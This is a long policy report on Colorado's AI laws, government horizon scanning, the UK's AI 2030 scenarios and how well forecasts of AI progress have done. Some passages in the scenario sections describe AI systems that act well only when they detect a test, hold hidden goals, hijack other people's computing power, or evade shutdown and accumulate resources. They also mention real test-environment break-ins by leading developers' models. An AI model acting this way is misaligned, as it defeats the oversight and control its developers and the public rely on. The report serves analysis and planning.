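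The legislators still had to predict which type of harm would matter, and they chose discrimination. For AI systems that talk to consumers, the 2024 law mainly required disclosure that the system was a machine, much as the EU did. In 2026 the state passed a separate chatbot law that requires operators to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from simulated emotional dependence and prepare responses to suicidal users, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

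### From signing to repeal

Governor Jared Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed the law in 2024, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for privacy and civil rights. Attempts to amend the law failed in the 2025 regular session and again in a special session that Polis had called partly for that purpose. Legislators could agree only to delay the start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

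On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, asked a federal court to block the law. It argued that the law compelled speech, regulated businesses outside Colorado, denied equal protection and was unconstitutionally vague. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* quotes xAI's objections to "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination" as poorly defined terms. The complaint is stronger for the last term, which the law never defined even though it let companies use AI to redress such discrimination. The law defined the other two at some length.

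The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court had ruled on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the order followed a joint motion from xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser.

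Legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed the bill on 14 May. A policy work group had already proposed a similar framework, so the process was somewhat less rushed than these dates suggest. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

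The repeal takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so the old duties may technically have applied from 30 June. Lawyers still generally describe the 2024 law as replaced before it took effect. The discrepancy made little practical difference because Weiser had confirmed, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, that he would not enforce the law over the summer.

### The two laws compared

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the term "high-risk" and covers automated decision-making technology, meaning software that processes personal data and produces scores, rankings or other outputs for decisions about people.

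| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| When the main duties apply | AI makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | Software materially influences a consequential decision |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks | No new duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk-management programme | Yes, with regular updates | None |
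| Impact assessment | Yearly, and after a substantial change | None |
| Developer's information for deployers | Foreseeable uses, known and foreseeable risks, tests for bias | Intended uses, known risks and limits, instructions |
| Notice before a decision | Normally sent directly to the person | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, the AI's contribution, type and source of data | The software's role, within 30 days; details of the data on request |
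| Correcting personal data | Yes | Yes, but not predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Records | Assessments, for three years after the system's last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |
| Correcting a violation | A defence for companies that find and fix it themselves | Usually 60 days to fix it after a warning, until 2030 |

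The 2026 law kept the 2024 law's provisions on notices, explanations and appeals, with changes, but removed most of the duties that a company had to carry out before anyone complained.

This would change the lender's work. If it refuses an applicant on 12 January 2027, it must already have displayed a notice that it uses such software, and it must explain by 11 February what part the software played. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would bar the lender from simply citing "internal standards or policies". The lender could say that it based the refusal on the applicant's credit score and length of employment. If a score was a main reason, the lender would also have to disclose the score and the data behind it.

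The applicant could then correct a wrong employment date, though not the score itself, and ask for a human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. These conditions are more precise than the 2024 law's provisions on appeals. A lender that already sends the notices required by federal credit law need not send another if those notices contain everything Colorado requires.

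To do all this, the lender has to know how its model affected one applicant, but it does not have to predict how the model might affect whole groups of people. The definitions changed in the same way, since the 2024 law would have applied if an output *could* alter a decision, while the 2026 law applies if the output *does* affect it. The word "foreseeable" appears throughout the 2024 law but nowhere in the new one. The new law still requires some prediction, because a developer that should know an update is likely to change the results materially must warn deployers about it.

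### What the repeal removed

Businesses had objected that the 2024 law would be expensive and hard to comply with. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry expected companies to avoid Colorado because of it. The objection was reasonable in the case of deployers, who often buy a model they cannot inspect and would have had to anticipate its faults from the developer's documents. Deployers can more easily plan for a duty to explain a decision already made.

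EPIC considers the deleted duty of care, risk programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general important protections. It adds that the new law exempts many of the organisations most likely to use such software. For example, most health-care organisations are exempt from its main duties except when making employment decisions.

Discrimination is often visible only in statistics, which supports EPIC's view. If the lender refuses 30% of fluent English speakers and 40% of people with limited English whose finances are just as good, it refuses 400 of every 1,000 applicants with limited English instead of 300. All 400 receive an accurate letter about their scores and employment, but no letter mentions the gap. If one in twenty asks for a review, a person looks at 20 cases, about five of them from the extra 100. A yearly assessment that compared the two groups could have found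 the gap.

The lender still has a financial reason to look for the gap, because people can sue under existing discrimination law. The 2026 law requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the law also voids contract clauses that would protect either company from paying for its own discriminatory acts. The letters may give an applicant a first clue, but proving a pattern would require data about other applicants, which the new law does not make the lender collect or compare.

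Colorado's experience can't settle this disagreement, because the state never enforced the 2024 law. There are no completed yearly assessments to show whether lenders would have found hidden discrimination or merely filled in forms, and the costs businesses feared were also forecasts. The repeal is also poor evidence that foreseeability is unworkable as a legal standard, because legislators acted under pressure from industry, a lawsuit and the federal government, and no court had decided whether the law was too vague.

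### Rules due by January 2027

The 2026 law requires Weiser to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day it takes effect. His office published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked that the final rules not apply until at least twelve months after they are published. Weiser's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw considers too vague to plan around. The complaint suggests that businesses are still uncertain what the law requires, even without the duty to foresee discrimination.

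EPIC called the draft rules a positive step but told the hearing that many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. Weiser does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

xAI's lawsuit may not be over either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the suit could delay the new law, while EPIC thought the repeal might leave the company with little to challenge. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the case was continuing in October.

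## Horizon scanning and the UK government's AI scenarios

Colorado's legislators expected each company to foresee how its own software might do harm. Governments also try to look ahead, sometimes years before anyone drafts a law. One method is horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. The Government Office for Science, which advises the British government on science, uses a 2013 definition in *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight*. That definition covers opportunities as well as threats and extends beyond the current parliament.

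### From an early sign to a decision

Suppose an EU official had run a horizon scan in early 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. She would first choose a scope, such as harms the draft did not cover that consumer AI products might cause over the next five years. The scope would have to be narrow enough for her to review the material, but wide enough to include risks the draft had missed.

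She would then gather weak signals, which are early, scattered evidence that may turn out to mean nothing. Italy's February 2023 order against the companion chatbot Replika was one. She could add download figures, complaints on user forums and new patents. In *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*, the OECD, which advises its mostly rich member countries on policy, also suggests generative AI and crowd forecasting, in which many people estimate how likely an event is.

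Next, the official has to work out what the signals mean. One technique the OECD recommends is the futures wheel. She writes a development in the middle of a page, its direct effects around it, and the effects of those effects further out. From "people talk to chatbots for company" she might get to "teenagers do so too", and then to "some of them turn to a chatbot in a crisis". Another technique is cross-impact analysis, in which she considers how each development would change the chance of the others. For example, cheaper language models would make companion apps more likely, and a scandal about one app would make new rules more likely.

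By now she may have 60 possible problems and time to pursue five. She could rank them by how much harm they might do, how soon, and how hard they would be to correct later. Collingridge's dilemma is a good reason to include the last criterion.

Finally, she has to give the result to someone who can act on it. A general memo about emotional attachment to machines would probably go unread, but a note asking Parliament's negotiators whether to add companionship to the list of high-risk uses would have given them a decision to make. The EU has since created one formal channel for such warnings, which lets independent experts send qualified alerts to the AI Office.

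### What governments do, and where it breaks down

The OECD examined 129 scanning exercises from 2020 to 2025 for its 2026 review, *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*. Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute, contributed to the review with its *Scan of scans* project, which collected 64 openly available scans. The OECD found that practices differed widely between organisations, from small government units to international initiatives, and that the use of AI to analyse the material was growing. The technologies it highlights include quantum technologies, advanced materials and bioengineering.

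The OECD identifies interpreting early signals as a particular difficulty. A weak signal usually fits several explanations. A jump in downloads of companion apps, for example, could be the start of widespread emotional dependence or a short-lived fad. AI tools let a small team read far more documents, but they may not help much with this problem, because pattern-finding software tends to find subjects that many people are already writing about, and weak signals are rare by definition.

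Even a correct interpretation may not influence a decision. The OECD (2023) calls the distance between foresight expertise and its use in policy the "impact gap". To help address this familiar problem, the Government Office for Science had SOIF, a foresight organisation, study how eight countries, including Finland and Singapore, sustain foresight work. The OECD's *Tools for agility* (2025) pairs foresight with policy experiments, which let a government test an idea before committing to it. That seems wise, because a scan that suggests something may go wrong cannot show that a proposed remedy works.

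There is little evidence on how accurate horizon scans are. Measuring their accuracy would take at least two figures. Suppose a scan lists 50 developments, and five years later ten of them have turned out to matter, along with five that the scanners missed. Then 20% of the listed developments mattered (10 of 50), and the scan included 67% of the developments that mattered (10 of 15). The scanners could raise the second figure by listing 200 developments, but the first would fall and officials would stop reading the scans.

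The OECD's summary of its review gives neither figure, though it calls for robust standards. The figures would also be hard to collect, because a warning that leads a government to prevent a harm looks like a false alarm afterwards, and a researcher who studies only published scans will miss those that governments keep private.

### Asking a panel of experts

Horizon scanners often need experts to help them interpret signals, and the Delphi method is a common way to consult them. An organiser sends each expert the same questionnaire, reports the group's answers without names so that a prominent expert can't dominate the discussion, and asks everyone to reconsider. The original method is meant to produce agreement, often on a forecast, while a policy Delphi is used to find disagreements and the reasons behind them, since a question such as how to regulate AI has no single correct answer.

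In mid-2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a policy Delphi on European AI governance, which they describe in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They invited 203 experts, of whom 22 answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second. Twelve people answered both, so the panel had 29 members. The first round included eight academics, seven people from think tanks and campaign groups, five EU policymakers and only two people from industry. Panel members rated statements from 1 to 5 for likelihood and desirability, and explained their answers.

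Ojanen and colleagues recorded a "high" consensus when more than 80% of the experts chose neighbouring points on the scale. Eighteen of the 22 experts (82%) thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation, so this statement reached high consensus. If one of the 18 had answered differently, the figure would have been 77% and the consensus only "medium", so percentages from such a small panel are a rough guide.

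The experts were much less sure that the AI Act's risk-based approach would remain suitable as general-purpose models became more capable. About 34% considered this likely, 24% unlikely, and 43% chose the middle of the scale. Ojanen and colleagues record a low consensus for "neutral to likely" because 67% chose one of those answers, but this label overstates the panel's confidence.

In the second round, the experts rated six ways to keep the Act flexible as technology changed. Some 84% thought it important to give the authorities enough resources for enforcement, and 78% thought it important to update the Act through delegated acts and similar measures. Only 61% said the same of the risk-based approach itself, and regulatory sandboxes (schemes in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision) came last. The AI Office had a small staff in 2026, which suggests the panel was right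 to worry about resources.

Asking the experts separately about likelihood and desirability also helped distinguish their expectations from their hopes. Although 86% considered robust global governance of AI by 2030 desirable, only 28% thought it likely.

The study's main weakness is that nine in ten of the people invited did not answer the first questionnaire, and those who did may have been unusually keen on regulation. Ojanen and colleagues also admitted new members in the second round and did not show the panel the full results of the first, which made the study closer to two related surveys than to a conventional Delphi. They got the wider range of opinions they wanted, but could not see whether experts changed their minds after hearing each other's arguments.

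### How the UK built its 2023 scenarios

The Government Office for Science had its experts write scenarios, which are coherent descriptions of possible futures used to test plans. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) reports that the office consulted more than 70 people from universities, industry and government. The office worked quickly because the results had to feed into the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023.

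The team began with 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", which were both important and hard to predict. These were how capable AI would be, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. For each, the team described two extreme outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI would improve gradually and only respond to requests. At the high end, it would be an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to match people at most mental tasks, set its own goals and improve itself.

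Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

The team reduced this number through morphological analysis, comparing the outcomes in pairs and rejecting every combination that contained a pair that made no sense together. For example, if the team had decided that very limited AI could not also be very widely used, it would have removed eight of the 32, because the other three uncertainties can combine in eight ways (2 × 2 × 2). The real analysis left 13 combinations. Experts then voted for those they found most diverse and interesting, and the team turned five into full scenarios, scoring each uncertainty from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

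| 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers release powerful agents in the late 2020s, and people use them for both scientific discoveries and attacks. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, large companies sell specialised systems that replace many workers. In the "Wild West" scenario, there are many kinds of moderately capable AI, some of it from authoritarian states, and the police cannot keep up with the fraud. In the Knife's Edge scenario, a large company releases what it calls AGI, which passes the agreed safety checks although nobody can test everything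 it can do. In AI Disappoints, progress slows and investors leave.

Officials can stress-test a policy against the scenarios without knowing which one is most likely. Suppose an official wants to make developers report safety tests for every model above a compute threshold. In the Knife's Edge scenario, the rule would cover the most dangerous system, but that system's test results might be unreliable. In the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario, the rule could miss the dangerous agents, because their developers combine smaller systems that need less compute. The official might then add a power to designate models below the threshold, as the EU did.

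The method makes a team consider combinations that might never come up in conversation. But the vote favoured interesting futures, which may not be the most likely. The team also deliberately left out largely favourable futures, as well as any action by the UK government so that officials could add their own policies. No scenario scored above 3 for global cooperation, so officials could not use the set to test how a policy would work if countries cooperated closely.

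### The 2023 scenarios and what happened

The office dated its report January 2024 but did not publish it until April 2025, so outsiders could not criticise or use the scenarios for more than a year. The delay also weakened one of the report's best features, a short list of "key turning points in 2025" for each scenario. These were predictions when the team wrote them, but four months of 2025 had passed before the public saw them.

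| Scenario | Turning point expected in 2025 | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips, and only large developers can afford them | No. The largest computing clusters kept growing |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Data-centre shortages push developers towards specialised systems | No. Leading developers moved towards general agents |
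| AI "Wild West" | Competitively priced AI from authoritarian states goes on sale worldwide | Yes. China's DeepSeek released a cheaply trained model in January |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A new model architecture restores confidence in further progress | Partly. Progress continued, but mainly through new training methods |
| AI Disappoints | Investors abandon AI and cause a brief financial crisis | No. Outside funding for AI companies more than tripled |

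The five scenarios could not all come true, so three misses are not a bad result. AI's capabilities were the more serious surprise. In 2023 the team described AI's planning and reasoning as limited. It discussed Auto-GPT, a program that used GPT-4 to divide a goal into smaller tasks and carry them out, and noted that users often found it stuck in a loop. The team asked whether truly autonomous agents would exist by 2030. The Government Office for Science's second edition, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), already described agents that completed software tasks lasting hours.

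The team also focused mainly on larger models, more data and possible new architectures as sources of progress. It mentioned new training methods for reasoning without saying which might succeed. According to the 2026 edition, the biggest recent gains have come from training after the initial stage, especially training that teaches models to reason before they answer. A regulator reading the 2023 chapter would have had good reason to watch training compute, but little warning that it would become a less reliable guide.

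The team was better at foreseeing the difficulty of testing general systems. In the scenario "On the Knife's Edge", evaluators cannot tell whether a system is safe or is behaving well because it detects the test. Bengio and colleagues were reporting this problem by early 2026, whereas the scenario had placed it close to 2030, in a far more capable system.

Capable open models also arrived earlier than Unpredictable Advanced AI described, and from a different source. In that scenario, researchers leave the big companies, join the open-source community and overtake their former employers in the late 2020s. Instead, Chinese companies have released open models close behind the leaders since January 2025. The Government Office for Science put the gap at about three months in its 2026 edition. The "Wild West" scenario did include advanced AI from authoritarian states, so an official who read both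 scenarios would have been better prepared than one who read either alone.

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, agents pirate software and hijack other people's data and computing power to reach their goals. This closely resembles the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026. But in the scenario, the trouble begins with open-source agents, while the large companies' safety measures keep pace with their products. The real break-ins happened during the large companies' tests, so a policy based on the scenario would have anticipated the harm but monitored open-source developers instead of the large companies.

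The 2023 team presented companionship as a benefit of a good AI future, because AI could reduce isolation and provide care at any hour. By 2026 it was warning of dependence, and in two of the new scenarios many young people rely on AI companions or prefer them to human friends. The EU's drafters had underestimated the same danger, and a group of 70 experts using a formal method apparently did little better.

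### What changed in the 2026 edition

The office published its new scenarios in June 2026, after working with the UK's AI Security Institute and science department. It rewrote every scenario but thought the five original uncertainties still held up, and it renamed some of them. It also separated labour displacement from "use", making it a sixth uncertainty, because companies can adopt AI widely without dismissing many workers.

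| 2026 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The numbers look more precise than they are. An annex to the same report gives Slow Burn's access score as 2, for example.

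Capability scores are not comparable between the two editions either. The "Wild West" scored 3 for capability, and its main advances were fake videos, cloned voices and convincing text. Open Frontier, which replaced it, scores only 1, yet its AI outperforms experts in software engineering and writes nearly all code. The Government Office for Science says that a score of 1 now means the weakest AI plausible for 2030, which would still be substantially more capable than the AI of mid-2026. AI Disappoints, the 2023 scenario most pessimistic about capability, described systems that struggle with complex reasoning. It has no real equivalent in the new set because progress made it obsolete in less than three years.

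The most dangerous scenario changed even more. The team merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into the Knife's Edge to form Take-Off, and lowered the safety score from 4 to 1. In the Knife's Edge, the leading system had passed its checks, but experts had doubts. In Take-Off, the leading system has acquired hidden goals during training and controls critical infrastructure, and its developers dismiss the warning signs because they are in a race. Progress is rapid because AI automates AI research. In 2023 the team had treated a self-improving superintelligence as a "wildcard", its term for something possible but unlikely by 2030.

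Augmented Growth is an entirely new scenario in which AI becomes about as good as an average person at most mental tasks, allied countries agree on safety standards, and unemployment stays stable. It lets officials test a policy against a future with close cooperation, which the first edition did not allow.

The new edition, however, no longer includes the lists of turning points. Each scenario now ends with an outlook to 2040, and the dated events in the narratives begin in 2028, with a market correction and a slowdown in progress. The authors advise officials to choose their own indicators of which way events are heading. As a result, the scenarios will take longer to become outdated but are harder to check. A few signs to look for in 2027 would have helped regulators.

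In Open Frontier, a scenario in the new edition, rogue AI systems evade shutdown and accumulate resources after their operators lose control of them. The month after the edition's publication, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The incident was much less severe than the scenario, but it again came from a leading developer's test environment, whereas Open Frontier places much of the danger in open models that are hard to monitor.

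### The OECD's four trajectories

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, uses a much simpler design. The paper, which the OECD published in February 2026, describes four paths on which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It defines the level AI reaches on each with the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a trial scale for comparing what AI systems can do. The Northlines reports that Hobbs and colleagues consider all four paths plausible, from a plateau near the level of early 2026 to AI that broadly surpasses people.

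The OECD's paths are easier to check because they have only one main variable. Researchers could rate new models on the same indicators every year to see which path AI was following. Several models released later in 2026 advanced the frontier, so progress did not stop in February of that year, though it could still stall at a higher level. None of the British scenarios includes a complete stall. Even in Slow Burn, AI keeps improving until at least 2028.

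But the speed of progress alone is a poor guide to harm. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, yet unemployment remains stable in one and reaches recession levels in the other. The difference comes from how many companies control AI, how fast businesses adopt it and whether it replaces workers or helps them. An employment ministry would therefore learn more from the British scenarios than from the OECD's four paths, though those paths might be enough for an official deciding how often to review a compute threshold.

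The two sets are not fully independent, because the British office lists Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's first author, among the outside experts who contributed to its new edition. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. The OECD's work has been used at least once. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the trajectories contributed to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

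### Testing scenarios, and whether they changed anything

Readers can measure how good a forecaster is by checking many probability forecasts against what happened, but they can't do this with scenarios. The Government Office for Science declines to estimate how likely its scenarios are, and expects the real future to combine parts of all of them. The scenarios also assume that the UK government does nothing, which is bound to be false.

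Requiring every detail of a scenario to come true would be too harsh a test. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each with a 70% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is under 3% (0.7¹⁰). Counting individual matches would overstate the scenarios' accuracy, because five long and varied stories will contain something that resembles almost any event, particularly when the reader already knows what happened.

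In a fairer test, someone who has not read the scenarios would list, say, the ten AI developments since 2023 that caused regulators the most trouble. A second person would count how many appeared in the scenarios and how many in an ordinary government briefing from the same month. If the scenarios contained seven and the briefing six, the exercise would have added little foresight for its cost.

Even that would not show whether scenarios improve decisions, which is their purpose. A government could test this by giving half of its policy teams a scenario workshop and the other half a normal review, then comparing some years later how many plans in each group had needed emergency changes. Nobody seems to have run either test on the British scenarios.

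The Government Office for Science says that the 2023 scenarios are in regular demand and that departments have used them widely to stress-test policies, but it does not name a policy that changed as a result. Some may have changed without a public record, because governments rarely publish the advice behind a decision. But the "low regret" actions that the 2023 team drew from the scenarios were to reduce bias, improve people's AI skills and strengthen international cooperation. These are sensible in almost any future, and officials could have proposed them without the scenarios.

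The best-documented use is by the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the new scenarios to its own field. Its team interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, first to check whether the scenarios were credible and then to explore what each would mean for patients and staff. The published account does not mention any decision that followed from this work.

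The department also treated advanced AI as a certainty and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. It argued that the important question for health care is how Britain uses such AI, not whether it will exist. That is a reasonable assumption given how fast AI has improved, but it removes some of the uncertainty that the scenarios were meant to preserve. The department left out Slow Burn, in which unreliable systems and public opposition limit the use of AI in health care. A hospital budget that relies on large savings from AI would be in most trouble in that scenario.

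## How well forecasts of AI progress have done

A forecast, unlike a scenario, gives a number and a date, so anyone can check it afterwards. A legislator who chooses a compute threshold or a date for reviewing a law relies on a forecast of AI progress, even if nobody writes it down. Over the past two years, most people who wrote down their forecasts underestimated how much AI would progress.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months

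In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts by several groups against 18 months of events. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

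Several of the questions came from LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, uses to collect forecasts about AI. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and also scored his own forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
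| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help, at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
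| When AI would solve an open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey: about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. The largest error was in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The median researcher had not expected AI to solve such a problem for about another 28 years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

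He traces his errors to two habits. First, he often predicted a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last. The faster trend continued. Second, he thought about test scores in percentage points when he should have thought in multiples. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a few months, adding two points each period gives 12% five periods after the 2% score, while doubling each period gives 64%.

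Todd's verdict depends partly on which questions he chose. Many of them concern benchmark scores and revenue, which grew very quickly. He and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Events overall have moved only 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, although revenue has been higher than in the scenario. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's largest AI company.

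### Tournaments and surveys

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts. The institute later scored the questions that had come due by 2025. One was about AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI reached that standard in July 2025, a result to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

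A common measure for such forecasts is the Brier score:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast therefore scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. The superforecasters' score here is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' is 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One question proves little, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but both groups had also underestimated progress on other benchmarks that the institute checked, which makes bad luck a poor explanation.

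Another group of forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, when the best model scored 40.7%. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of his panel, had expected a lower score even at the end of 2026. An official who commissions a forecast could therefore get very different answers depending on whom she asks.

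Older surveys also give a mixed picture. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 352 researchers' predictions for 32 AI milestones after six years and judged them "just right" on the whole. Yet progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. Both can be true, because predictions can be accurate on average and still include large misses in each direction.

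Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. Their ranges for how well AI would do in a programming contest were so narrow and scattered that no outcome could have fallen within more than half of them.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. This measure takes longer to become outdated than an ordinary benchmark score. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced it with other METR researchers. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time.

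To find it, METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

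METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete. People often mistake it for the time a model can work alone, but models usually finish several times faster than people. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who is slower than a colleague who knows it well. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

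### An extrapolation that fell short

Someone who believes that the horizon doubles at a steady rate can project it forward:

later horizon = horizon now × 2^(months elapsed / doubling time)

In March 2025, Ziegler and colleagues estimated that the time horizon of AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model then had a horizon of roughly an hour, so at that rate the horizon would be about three hours eleven months later (1 × 2^(11/7)). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end is well above three hours.

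The choice of starting year explains most of the forecast error. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, and each produces a different forecast from the same starting time horizon of one hour.

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.3 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 5.9 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 13.6 hours |

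The bottom row is less impressive than it looks because METR calculated it in January 2026, when the results of 2025 were already known. A forecaster in March 2025 had only about a year of faster progress to extrapolate from, and a trend based on so few models could easily have been noise.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months and that the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours. These figures are inconsistent with the earlier ones, because a 12-hour horizon in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would have reached about 75 hours by late November. METR had added longer and harder tasks, and its old set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the gap does not mean that progress slowed.

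METR's change of tasks makes it hard to tell who forecast well. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too conservative. Her guess was close on METR's new tasks, but it would be far too low if the old trend were extended.

An earlier revision had a similar effect. When METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The data on the longest tasks are the least reliable, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

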